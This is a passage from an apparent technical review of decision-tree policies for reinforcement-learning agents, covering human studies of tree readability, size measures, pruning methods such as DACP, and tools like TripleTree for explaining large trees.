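This approach measures learners instead of setting a fixed limit, and one could apply it to an agent's trees. But a model trained on medical rules might predict badly for rules about speeds and angles, so its maker would need to repeat the experiments with the new readers. Learning a tree also differs from looking at one, since a path with eight tests may be easy to follow on paper but hard to recall a week later.

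Researchers have long assumed that simple trees are easy to memorise. The usual example is the fast-and-frugal tree, in which every test has at least one branch that leads straight to a decision. In *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree*, Chng remarks that the claim seemed to lack supporting behavioural studies.

### Two experiments with agents' trees

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave each of 15 participants a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network that could balance the pole in the CartPole task. In a decision list, the "yes" branch of each test leads directly to an action and the "no" branch leads to the next test. For each model, participants traced five states and predicted the action, then rated how interpretable and usable the model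 was.

Silva and colleagues had simplified the network to make the calculation bearable, reducing its weights to binary values and removing the non-linear steps between its layers. Even so, participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with either of them (p < 0.0001 in each case). When participants saw the full network after the questionnaire, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had had to use it.

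The comparison supports the claim that a small tree is more simulatable than a network. But Silva and colleagues judged the three aids by ratings and speed, and fast answers can be wrong. All the participants saw a tree of the same size, so the experiment can't show how large a tree can get before it loses its advantage over the network.

*ReShap* measured how accurately 50 people inferred a tree's action in four states of Ms. Pac-Man. It also timed them and afterwards asked how far they trusted the tree, from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would fully rely on them). In a separate task, they watched pairs of clips, one of the original network playing and one of its interpretable replacement, and rated their trust in each player.

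A study that tests only one tree can't show how size affects people's ability to follow it. If people got 95% of the inferences right with that tree, they might do as well with one twice as large, or they might get only 60% right. Testing a second tree of a different size, for the same agent and on the same states, would give some evidence. Testing several sizes would be better, because two can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some size.

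Four trials can also cover at most four paths through a tree. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to three levels, and if participants saw one of those, it had at most eight leaves. In a full tree with hundreds of leaves, four trials would leave almost all the paths unread. *ReShap* chose the decision tree for this experiment partly because it has the clearest if-then rules, so the result may not hold for its other two kinds of imitator either.

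A high trust rating is useful evidence that people understand a tree only if they also rate a faulty agent lower after reading its tree. People may trust a tree because its rules look tidy, even if the rules are bad, and they may trust the player in a clip because it collects many pellets.

### Why tracing a path is not enough

In the survey of animal trees, accuracy was 97.6% on the classifying questions but 72.8% on the discover questions. All the questions used trees with 3 to 11 leaves, so size can't account for the difference. Most of it probably comes from having to compare several leaves and know what to look for in the discover questions.

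The instructions may be partly responsible. In the pilot, only 62.5% of the answers to the discover questions were correct, and Piltaver and colleagues found that some respondents had misunderstood the task. Those respondents rated the questions as easy or very easy but got almost all of them wrong. Experiments that rely on ratings alone can miss such errors, because people who misread a tree may not notice.

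Predicting an agent over time adds a difficulty that classifying animals doesn't have. At 17.8 seconds per state, tracing the vehicle's next 1,000 steps by hand would take almost five hours, and an error rate of 2.4% would produce about 24 wrong actions. The reader would also need to know the vehicle's speed and position at every step, which depend on its earlier actions and on the road. In practice, people have to summarise the rules to predict behaviour in general, as in "it slows down whenever something is close", and a tracing test does not check such summaries.

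A reader can trace every state correctly and still miss a fault in the tree. Suppose that one leaf in a tree with 16 leaves has the wrong action, and that an experiment uses four states, each ending at a different leaf chosen at random. The chance that one of them ends at the faulty leaf is only one in four. Even if one does, a tracing test counts whatever action is printed there as the right answer, so a participant who answers "accelerate" for a vehicle about to hit a wall is marked correct if that is the printed action.

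*ReShap* scores an inference as correct if it matches the tree's action, even when the tree is a surrogate and the network it approximates acts differently. Someone who traced the LunarLander tree perfectly would still mispredict the network's action in more than a fifth of the recorded states.

### Counting leaves instead of asking people

Most projects report a number computed from the tree. Piltaver and colleagues checked several of these numbers against the average ratings of their 11 trees:

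| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Sum of the leaves' depths | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Branches per test | 0.17 |

People found larger trees harder to take in, and the number of leaves was the best predictor of this, but these are correlations across only 11 trees, all about animals. They don't show that a reader will find a fault more easily in one agent's 15-leaf tree than in a different agent's 20-leaf tree.

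Depth is a better guide to the work of tracing, but it measures only the longest path. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every path has three tests. In a chain with eight leaves, where each test has a leaf on at least one side, the paths have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 tests. The chain is more than twice as deep, but if 90% of the agent's states end at its first leaf and the rest are spread evenly over the others, a state takes only about 1.4 tests on average.

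Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that captures this. It adds up the depths of all the leaves, each multiplied by a weight:

difficulty = Σ *w*ₗ × *d*ₗ

Here *d*ₗ is the depth of leaf *l* and *w*ₗ its weight. If the weight is the share of recorded states that reach the leaf, the sum is the average number of tests per state. For the braking tree fitted to ten records, half of the states need one test and half need two, so the average is 1.5.

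They also tried a version that adds up the number of branches at each test along the path. It correlated better with the ratings, at 0.90, or 0.94 with the leaves weighted by their share of cases. When every test has two branches, this version is exactly twice the first, so the choice between them makes no difference for most agents' trees.

Weighting by frequency favours trees that put common situations near the top, which suits someone who mostly looks up ordinary states. But a long path to an emergency rule then barely counts against a tree, because the agent seldom uses it. Piltaver and colleagues allow other weights, such as the importance of the outcome. For an agent, one could give more weight to leaves where a mistake is serious, much as VIPER does with states.

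Kohler and colleagues measure the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy. When the policy is a tree, these measures are closely related to these counts, since running time depends mainly on how many tests a state passes through, and memory on how many nodes the tree has. They have the advantage of also applying to programs and networks, which have no leaves to count. But they don't reflect how easily people understand the features. A computer compares "component 7" with a threshold as quickly as it compares "speed", and renaming every feature F1, F2 and so on would change neither measure.

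Counting tests and leaves doesn't measure that difference either. The survey preferences fit Freitas's point that familiar attributes can make up for a tree's larger size. Respondents' preference for meaningful names over meaningless ones was 1.54, not far below the 1.92 for 4 leaves over 10. This support is only indirect, because nobody had to choose between a large tree with good names and a small one with bad names.

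Several close thresholds on the same feature also make a tree harder to read, according to *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), a project on explaining health risks. The project instead grouped the numbers into categories used by Britain's National Health Service. In a vehicle's tree, speed tests at 48, 50 and 53 km/h might confuse people more than tests on three different features, even though the number of leaves is the same.

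### What the citations for readable trees support

Piltaver and colleagues trace the praise for readable trees back to the 1980s. By 1987, Michie was describing the ability to produce easily understood trees as a main feature of one family of algorithms. For over two decades, the claim that trees are easy to understand rested on experts' experience and judgement. Piltaver and colleagues think the first empirical study of how comprehensible such models are was probably Allahyari and Lavesson's comparison, published in 2011.

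Papers on agents still cite works of that kind. Silva and colleagues cite Lipton's critique when they call trees the standard technique for interpretable machine learning. Ringer and Tokic cite both the critique and Freitas's article. Piltaver and colleagues describe Freitas's article as a review that relies on expert judgement, and present their own survey as an alternative.

The experiments support narrower claims. People traced CartPole states faster with a small tree than with a simplified network, and they preferred the tree. Students judged trees easier to understand than rules, but business students did better with tables than with trees. None of these results shows that an agent's tree with hundreds of leaves is easier to understand than another explanation of the same agent.

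### Is there a maximum number of leaves?

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) gives five to nine as the limit of human understanding, citing a 2000 publication by Feldman. The paper applies this limit to the length of an explanation, which for a tree is the number of tests on one path. It would be a very loose limit on the size of the whole tree, because a balanced tree with five tests on every path has 32 leaves, and one with nine has 512.

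Other numbers were choices made in designing a study, and they don't show the most that people can handle. The health project's complete tree had 19 leaves and a depth of five, but its test with people used several trees with a depth of four so that their structures would be comparable. The researchers set this depth to make the trees larger, since fitting them to less data had made them very small. The 11 leaves in the animal survey were based on what would fit legibly on a screen.

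No numerical limit on leaves has experimental support as a general rule. What the evidence does support varies with the task:

| Task | Best available evidence | What follows for size |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one state | People trained in computing were right 97.6% of the time with small trees about animals | About ten leaves is safe for such readers, and the upper limit is unknown |
| Predict behaviour in general | Ratings of whole trees got steadily worse between 3 and 10 leaves | Fewer is better, with no clear cut-off |
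| Find a fault | Students missed more than a third of unusual properties in trees with 3 to 11 leaves | Even a small tree is no guarantee |

Not even the first row applies to people without technical training who read an agent's tree, so the practical approach is to test the diagram on a few intended readers. Its maker can fit trees of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 leaves to the same agent and ask all three kinds of question about each. To test fault-finding, the maker can change the action at one leaf and see whether people notice. The order of the trees should vary from person to person because readers improve with practice. Piltaver and colleagues noticed this effect in an early version of their survey and rotated the order of their questions to spread it evenly.

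A small test can produce a perfect score even when the true error rate is high. If 20 people each answer one question correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 people and no mistakes, the upper limit is about 3%, which is still high if the fault people miss is an agent accelerating towards an obstacle.

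## Why agents' trees grow, and what keeping them small costs

Some readers struggle to grasp a whole tree of ten leaves, and agents' trees often have hundreds. The trees grow partly because some rules that are short in words take many leaves to draw. The rest of the growth comes from fitting, because CART keeps splitting a leaf as long as its recorded actions differ, even if the difference earns no reward.

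### Doubling and repetition

Each extra level of tests can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *h* can have up to 2^*h*. A tree also has to repeat rules that apply in more than one branch. Suppose a vehicle drives cautiously if the road is wet or if it is dark, and normally otherwise. Cautious driving takes ten leaves and normal driving takes three:

```
             road wet?
            /         \
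          yes          no
          /             \
  CAUTIOUS RULES        dark?
   (10 leaves)         /     \
                     yes      no
                     /         \
            CAUTIOUS RULES   NORMAL RULES
             (10 leaves)      (3 leaves)
```

Ten of the tree's 23 leaves are copies. In a decision diagram, several branches can lead to the same node, so both "yes" branches could share one set of cautious rules, leaving 13 end points. If the vehicle also drives cautiously in fog, that adds another ten leaves to the tree but only one test to the diagram.

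In extreme cases, a decision diagram is far smaller than the equivalent tree. Suppose a machine runs if an odd number of its ten switches are on. Every path through a tree must test all ten switches, so the tree has 1,024 leaves. A decision diagram needs only 19 tests and two end points, because it only has to separate odd from even counts after each switch. However, 512 different paths lead to each end point, so readers can no longer treat an end point as a single if-then rule, as they could a leaf of the tree.

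### A slanted boundary needs many steps

Each split in a CART tree compares one feature with one number. Suppose two features, *x* and *y*, both range from 0 to 1, and the agent turns right if *x* is greater than *y* and left otherwise. If we plot the states as a square, the boundary between the actions is the diagonal, which a tree can only approximate with steps.

To do this, we can cut the square into *k* columns of equal width. In each column, we put a threshold on *y* halfway up the piece of the diagonal that crosses it. Every column has two leaves, for a total of 2*k*. The threshold and the diagonal enclose two small triangles in which the tree gives the wrong action. Each triangle is 1/(2*k*) wide and 1/(2*k*) high, so its area is 1/(8*k*²). The total error is therefore

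*k* × 2 × 1/(8*k*²) = 1/(4*k*)

| Columns | Leaves | Share of the square with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves, even though the rule is only "turn right if *x* is greater than *y*".

Agents that chase or avoid something often need to compare its position with their own. Xiong and colleagues present a tree with eight leaves for a tiger hunting an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid. Whether the tiger should move up or down depends on which animal is higher, but each test in the tree checks only one animal's position. In open areas, the tiger moves up if its own height is at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and down otherwise. Xiong and colleagues describe this as moving up when the tiger is below its prey. But if the antelope is in the bottom row and the tiger is one row above it, at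 0.25, the rule moves the tiger up, away from the antelope.

### Oblique splits

An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several features. Weights of 1 for *x* and −1 for *y* give the test "*x* − *y* > 0", which reproduces the diagonal exactly with two leaves instead of 50 or 500.

Fitted weights are seldom so simple. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* prints a policy for this task that computes three weighted sums and takes the action with the highest. One of them is

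0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

An oblique split compares a sum like this with a threshold. A reader has to multiply and add to find which side a state falls on, and no everyday word describes the states on either side. The weights are also a poor guide to importance. Velocity's weight is 32 times as large as position's, but velocity ranges only from −0.07 to 0.07, while position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6. Over its full range, velocity changes the sum only about two and a half times as much as position does.

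If a weighted sum has a clear meaning, the tree's maker can supply it as a named feature. For example, the tiger's height minus the antelope's is a weighted sum that readers will understand at once if the test is labelled "tiger below antelope?". The speed differences in the traffic experiment by Bewley and colleagues are also features of this kind.

### Short paths through mazes

With oblique splits, even an optimal policy for a complicated task can be a shallow tree. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove this for mazes with *k* box-shaped obstacles in *d* dimensions, where the agent moves one step at a time along an axis and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. These mazes always have an optimal policy that is a tree whose depth grows no faster than log *k* + 2^*d*.

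In a flat maze, where *d* is 2, the construction works as follows:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into straight lines, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. Use tests on *x* and *y* to find which of the resulting rectangles the agent is in, halving the remaining possibilities each time.
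4. For each corner of that rectangle, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

Mansour and colleagues show that one of the shortest routes always runs through these corners. The tree needs weighted sums for the comparisons in step 4. The weights are simple, because comparing two opposite corners amounts to testing whether *x* + *y* or *x* − *y* exceeds some number.

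Ten obstacles give up to 21 lines in each direction, which make up to 22 columns and 22 rows. Finding the column takes at most five tests, finding the row takes at most another five, and choosing among four corners takes three, so no path is longer than 13 tests. But the tree can have hundreds of leaves, because there are up to 484 rectangles and each has at least one leaf of its own.

The term 2^*d* comes from the number of corners, which is 8 in three dimensions but 1,024 in ten. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for tasks with few dimensions.

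Mansour and colleagues claim in their paper's title that mazes require no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* objects that they base this claim on the policy being a tree rather than a network, and asks how they can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The objection is fair, because they define an interpretable policy as a tree with linear tests and measure its complexity only by its depth, so the theorem guarantees only that paths are short.

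A leaf that contains an instruction such as "keep moving right while *x* is below 6" makes the tree easy to trace, because the reader doesn't have to start again from the top after every step.

### Leaves that earn nothing

Agents' trees also grow because nothing stops them. Under Ringer and Tokic's limit of 1,024 leaves, even the CartPole tree grew far larger than necessary. Their MountainCar tree stopped at 340 leaves, although its limit was 2,048.

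A tree fitted to recordings may use leaves for choices that don't affect the return. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) show this with a four-cell grid in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*. The agent has to reach the bottom right cell, where it stays and earns a point for every further step, whatever it does. An optimal tree needs only one test, which checks whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, it moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

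Kohler and colleagues first trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. In the goal cell all four actions are equally good, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program takes the first action on its list, the agent usually moves left there. Its policy then uses three actions (right, down and left), but a tree with one test has only two leaves. When VIPER imitated this agent with a one-test tree, it often missed the optimal tree, though it almost always found that tree when the program broke ties at random.

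Copying the left-moving agent exactly takes three leaves instead of two, and the extra leaf adds no reward. A large network can have many arbitrary preferences of this sort. A tree meant to explain the network has to show them, although a tree that will replace it doesn't need them.

### Three ways to prune

Ringer and Tokic, whose paper was still under revision after its submission in May 2026, compare three ways of cutting a fitted tree down:

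- **Maximum depth** replaces every node below a certain level with a leaf for its most common action. They lower the limit step by step, each time starting from the original tree.
- **Maximum impurity** turns a node into a leaf if its recorded actions are nearly all the same.
- **Decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning** (DACP) removes the nodes that the agent visits least, provided the return stays high enough.

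Only DACP puts the tree in control of the task to decide what to remove:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Select a batch of the least-visited nodes. The batch size is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, so a tree of size 1,024 has a first batch of 32.
3. Remove the whole batch and measure the average return in new runs.
4. If the return is too low, split the batch in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
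5. Set aside the nodes that the tree can't do without, count the visits again and continue.
6. When no candidates remain, retry the nodes that were set aside. Stop when none of them can go either.

Testing nodes in batches saves test runs, which take most of the computing time. If one node in a batch of 32 is essential and the other 31 are not, repeatedly halving the batch finds it with 11 measurements instead of 32.

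### How the reward guard works

A rule that Ringer and Tokic call a reward guard determines when the return is too low. It has two settings, a tolerance δ for the loss in a single step and a stability factor φ for the total loss. If the original tree's average return is *R*, these give three limits:

- largest loss per step: Δ = δ × |*R*|
- floor: Φ = *R* − (1 − φ) × |*R*|
- ceiling: Γ = *R* − Δ

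The minimum return for the next tree is

min(max(previous return − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Suppose the original tree earns 200, with δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8 (invented settings). The largest loss per step is then 10, the floor is 160 and the ceiling is 190:

| Previous tree's return | Minimum for the next tree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 10 below the previous tree |
| 175 | 165 | 10 below the previous tree |
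| 165 | 160 | The floor applies |
| 230 | 190 | The ceiling applies |

The ceiling prevents one lucky measurement from setting a standard that no later tree can meet.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives a different rule, in which the minimum return is the lower of the floor and the previous tree's return minus Δ. After a tree that returns 165, the next can return as little as 155, the one after that 145, and so on. Under this rule the floor doesn't limit the total loss, so the formula in the main text is the better choice for anyone who wants that limit.

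### What pruning cost

In most tasks, returns fell gradually as the trees shrank, then dropped sharply beyond a certain point. In a few tasks, including Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, pruning temporarily raised the return. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning had removed overfitted branches. They conclude that DACP performed better in most tasks, though they describe the differences between the three methods as small.

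They list DACP's results in detail for LunarLanderContinuous, in which a spacecraft lands using engines with adjustable thrust:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the original agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 769 | 230.6 ± 110.2 | 87.6% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
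| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. It also passed 200, the usual threshold for counting this task as solved, with about 3% of the original tree's leaves.

The spreads are very large, however. If each average came from 100 runs and the figure after ± is the standard deviation, an average with a spread of 150 would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. Chance could explain the difference between 121 leaves and nearby sizes. The recovery at around 30 leaves is less likely to be chance, because several neighbouring trees share it. But the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck, and removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the average by 38 points. Anyone who picks a tree from such a list should measure it again in new runs before relying on its score.

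The unpruned tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had up to 1,024 leaves and earned 5,023 points, while the network earned 8,898. Ringer and Tokic attribute this gap, and the one for the two-legged walker (Walker2d), to the limit on leaves, though they did not test larger trees.

A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. Both robots have six motors, each taking a command from a continuous range, say from −1 to 1. A leaf contains one fixed command for each motor. If one motor should respond in proportion to one feature, 20 leaves keep the error within 0.05. If six motors should respond to six different features, a single tree needs a leaf for every combination, or 20⁶ = 64 million, to match that accuracy. With 1,024 leaves, it can provide only about three command levels per motor. Six separate trees, one for each motor, would need 120 leaves in total. Real walking requires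 fewer combinations because the motors work together, but a single tree for many continuous outputs is likely to be either large or crude.

### Why a rarely used branch can matter most

DACP treats rarely visited nodes as less important, but Ringer and Tokic added the guard because they acknowledge that some of these nodes are crucial. If a vehicle needs its emergency braking rule only once per run, removing that rule still makes every run end in a crash.

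The two simpler methods have no protection against this. Suppose a node covers 98 states in which the vehicle accelerates and two in which it brakes. Its impurity is 1 − 0.98² − 0.02² ≈ 0.04, so maximum-impurity pruning would soon turn it into a leaf marked ACCELERATE. Maximum-depth pruning would remove the braking rule if it were deep in the tree.

DACP's guard prevents the loss only if the danger appears in the test runs and lowers the average return by more than the tolerance. Suppose a crash lowers a run's return by 300 points and the braking rule prevents one crash in every 100 runs. Removing the rule lowers the average return by 3 points, which is within the tolerance of 10 in the example above. If the rule prevents one crash in every 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that 100 test runs won't include the danger.

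To preserve rules for rare dangers, the person building the tree can start some test runs in dangerous situations, count crashes separately from the return, or exempt certain leaves from pruning. These precautions also matter for surrogate trees, because readers of a tree without the braking rule would conclude that the network never brakes.

### Learning which questions to ask

One can train a small tree from the start instead of pruning a large one. Topin and colleagues designed an altered task in which the agent receives a small penalty for every comparison, so training favours small trees.

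Kohler and colleagues tested how well this works on their four-cell grid, whose best tree they knew. They show that the task becomes partially observable, meaning the agent has to act without knowing the full state, because it observes only the results of its comparisons. At the top of the tree, it can't tell the four cells apart.

Standard learning methods struggle with such tasks. The value of moving right at the top of the tree depends on how often the agent is in each cell at that moment, which changes whenever its policy changes. Correcting one estimate can therefore make others wrong. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard even when the task's rules are fully known, so no efficient general method is known.

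Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in only 3% of training runs. When the agent could observe the full state, it found an optimal policy in 50%. A more specialised version that used the full state only during training did better but was still unreliable. Across 100 different rewards for making a comparison, the most common result was a tree with no tests, which always takes the same action.

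To check the cause, Kohler and colleagues built a similar task in which the agent's action doesn't affect the next state, so hiding the state does no harm. The same learning methods consistently found the best tree there, which supports their conclusion that partial observability was the main obstacle.

They also reran the method on a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200, allowing at most two tests per path. Over 20 training runs, direct training with its best settings averaged 139 points. Imitation typically produced a tree with a single test on the pole's angular velocity, which scored 185, and its best tree scored 200 with only three leaves. The best directly trained tree scored 175, but the most common directly trained trees repeated one action or one test forever and scored 12 or less.

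Topin and colleagues had reported similar scores for direct training and imitation. They did not explain how they limited the depth, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several ways, which may account for some of the difference. The rerun also appears in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed. Even so, the rerun and the grid results together are a good reason not to expect direct training to work reliably. Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation, or trees whose structure is fixed in advance.

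### Regrowing the tree in every round

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), gives the tree the full state throughout training. It addresses a different problem, which is that a tree has no useful gradient. Training a neural network relies on gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the return. In a tree, moving a threshold slightly either changes no recorded action or abruptly changes several.

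DTPO therefore applies the gradient to the action probabilities instead of the thresholds, and in each round fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities. If the new tree doesn't improve the training objective, DTPO keeps the old one. A neural network helps estimate which actions were better than expected, but it is not part of the finished policy.

DTPO refits the whole tree in each round, so the tree can lose any behaviour missing from that round's data. DTPO therefore needs a large batch of data in every round, and about 15 million steps over the full training.

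They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with a limit of 16 leaves. VIPER's success depended on whether its teacher, a DQN, had learned the task. In a task where the agent has to cross a three-dimensional grid, the DQN and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO's tree scored 49.3. On a 12 × 12 frozen lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, VIPER's tree succeeded in 62% of runs and DTPO's in 15%. With a limit of 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally well.

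### Searching for the best tree

SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, requires a complete description of the task, with a finite list of states and the probability of every outcome. Instead of learning by trial and error, it calculates how much reward the current tree obtains from each state, searches for the tree that would best improve on this, and repeats the process.

They tested SPOT on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, limiting the trees to three levels of tests and therefore eight leaves. With an hour of computing time, results varied widely. On a scale where 1 appears to be the best possible return, the trees reached at least 0.99 in two models of wireless networks, but none got above 0.003 in a model of computers sharing a communication channel.

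The largest gain the paper reports over an earlier method is 1,202%, for a communication protocol called firewire, where the return rose from 0.049 to 0.638. Such percentages mean little when the starting value is close to zero. SPOT also achieved this return only when it started from a tree that the earlier method had found. When it started from scratch, it scored slightly below zero.

Each search looks for the best tree given the current estimates, which may not be the best tree overall. The proof that SPOT reaches an optimal policy assumes that a tree of the permitted size can represent one. Xiong and colleagues stopped each search after five minutes and kept the best tree found by then. A poor result could therefore mean that eight leaves are too few or that the search needed more time.

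### Sizes and returns, task by task

The table compares trees with neural networks on the same tasks. "Near-optimal" entries come from the best of six training runs, so a single run may do worse.

| Task | Features | Leaves | Tree's return | Network's return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 200 steps | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 | Kohler and colleagues |
| CartPole, 500 steps | 4 | 4 | near-optimal | 493 | Vos and Verwer |
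| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 2 | 8 | near-optimal | 0.74 | Vos and Verwer |
| Tiger and antelope | 4 | up to 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Vos and Verwer |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 27 | up to 16 | 0.86 | 0.98 | Vos and Verwer |
| Pendulum, two actions | 3 | 16 | near-optimal | −149 | Vos and Verwer |
| CartPoleSwingup | 5 | up to 16 | 444 | 599 | Vos and Verwer |
| CartPoleSwingup | 5 | 64 or 128 | near-optimal | 599 | Vos and Verwer |
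| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 32 | 206 | 262 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Swimmer | 8 | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 | Ringer and Tokic |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d | 17 | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |

Vos and Verwer give 64 leaves for CartPoleSwingup in their text but at least 128 in a caption. The entries with 1,024 leaves show how well a tree of that size performed, and a much smaller tree might do as well on Swimmer.

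A tree with only three or four leaves can balance a pole without losing any return. If the pole must first be swung up, the tree needs at least 16 times as many leaves, although the task has only one more feature. The number of features alone is therefore a poor guide to how large a tree must be.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* examined agents in a wider range of environments: eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games described by object positions instead of pixels. In Seaquest, a game with 180 features and 18 actions, none of its trees, linear policies or small networks reached the score that counted as solving the game. The best balance of simplicity and return came from a tree in Pong but from a small network in LunarLander, so using a small tree is not always the way to simplify a policy with the least loss of return.

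In a statistical model, the number of features was the strongest predictor of how long a good policy took to run, with 81% of the total importance. It had only 36% of the importance for predicting the policy's size in memory. These figures cover linear policies and networks as well as trees. Linear policies and networks use every feature at every step, whereas a tree can ignore most of them.

All these experiments use simulated tasks in which a list of numbers describes the state and the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions or motor commands. None tests agents built on language models, which read text and respond with text or commands. Fitting a tree to such an agent would require turning the text it reads into features, such as whether the last command failed, and sorting its responses into a limited number of actions. The leaf counts in the table don't show how large that tree would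 be.

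## Explaining a tree that is too large to show whole

Some trees stay large because further pruning would reduce return or fidelity too much. Researchers can still explain these trees one part at a time, or draw them in another form. Bewley and Lawry did both with TripleTree. They grew 200-leaf trees for a simple driving task and a 450-leaf tree for LunarLander, and explained them with maps, sentences and simulated routes instead of full tree diagrams.

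### Each leaf as a rectangle

A path sets at most a lower and an upper limit on each feature. If there are only two features, every leaf is therefore a rectangle on a map that has the features as its axes. The original braking tree looks like this:

```
  obstacle
  distance
     ^
     |                      |
     |      ACCELERATE      |
     |                      |      BRAKE
20 m +----------------------+
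     |        BRAKE         |
     +----------------------+----------------> speed
     0                   50 km/h
```

Together, the two BRAKE leaves form an L, so readers can see the rule "brake if fast or if something is close" at a glance. The order of the tests affects only where the line between the leaves cuts the L.

In the driving task, a vehicle moves along a straight road between two walls. Its position ranges from 0 to 3 and its speed from −0.1 to 0.1, where a negative speed means it is moving left. At each step, the agent raises or lowers the speed by 0.001. Hitting a wall ends the run and earns a reward or a penalty, and the vehicle also earns or loses points in proportion to its speed. Bewley and Lawry calculated the best policy for four versions of these rewards, recorded 10,000 states for each, and coloured the leaves of the resulting trees by action.

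In one version, hitting the left wall earns 1.5 points, hitting the right wall earns nothing, and speed earns points. The map for this version has an isolated region where the vehicle accelerates to the right. In these states, it can no longer avoid the right wall, so it speeds up to collect a few points before the crash. In another version, hitting either wall loses 100 points, and a Z-shaped boundary between the two actions keeps the vehicle swinging back and forth around the middle of the road. Both shapes would be hard to spot in a diagram with 200 leaves, because states that are next to each other on the map can be far apart in the tree.

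### Eight features on a flat map

The state in LunarLander has eight features: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. Each leaf is therefore an eight-dimensional box, and a two-dimensional map has to leave out six features. Bewley and Lawry do this in two ways.

**Projection** averages over the hidden features. It divides the map into small cells and finds all the leaves that overlap each cell, whatever their limits on the other six features. The colour of the cell is the average of their actions, and each leaf has the weight

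weight = number of states in the leaf × share of the leaf's rectangle that lies in the cell

Suppose two leaves overlap a cell. One has 300 states, a third of its rectangle in the cell and a side-engine setting of 0.6, so its weight is 100. The other has 100 states, half of its rectangle in the cell and a setting of −0.3, so its weight is 50. The cell shows (100 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.3) / 150 = 0.3.

Averaging can hide opposite actions. The side engine's settings run from −1 (full power one way) to 1 (full power the other way). If the lander fires fully one way when it tilts left and fully the other way when it tilts right, a map of its position may show the average, 0, which means the engine is off. When the actions are separate options instead of numbers, the map shows the most common one, so a rare emergency action disappears.

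The weights also assume that the states are spread evenly within each leaf. If a leaf covers altitudes from 0 to 1 but all its states are below 0.1, the method assigns nine-tenths of them to altitudes above 0.1, where none occurred.

**Slicing** fixes each hidden feature at one value and shows only the leaves that contain states with those values. Each rectangle shows the tree's actual action there rather than an average. But a map for an upright lander at rest shows nothing about a lander that is tilted and falling. Covering three values of each of the four hidden velocities and angles, with each leg both on and off the ground, would take 3⁴ × 2² = 324 position maps. Some slices are also physically impossible, such as one with both legs on the ground while the lander is high above it, yet the tree gives an action there too.

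One can also average over a limited range of values for the hidden features, such as only small tilts. Bewley and Lawry note that narrowing these ranges gradually turns a projection into a slice.

### Three kinds of sentence

TripleTree also explains single actions in words. These are the sentences for one state on the road, slightly reworded:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why this action? | The action is 0.001 because the position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and the speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. |
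| What would have changed it? | The action would be −0.001 if the speed were at least 0.045. |
| Why did it change later? | The action changed from 0.001 to −0.001 because the position was at least 1.48. |

The first sentence lists the limits of the leaf. The word "because" there is too strong, since crossing one of these limits may lead to another leaf with the same action. The third sentence suggests that this happened here, since the vehicle left its leaf's position range at 1.32, but the position that explains the switch is 1.48.

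The second sentence is a counterfactual. To find it, TripleTree looks for the nearest leaf with a different action:

1. List all the leaves that have the other action.
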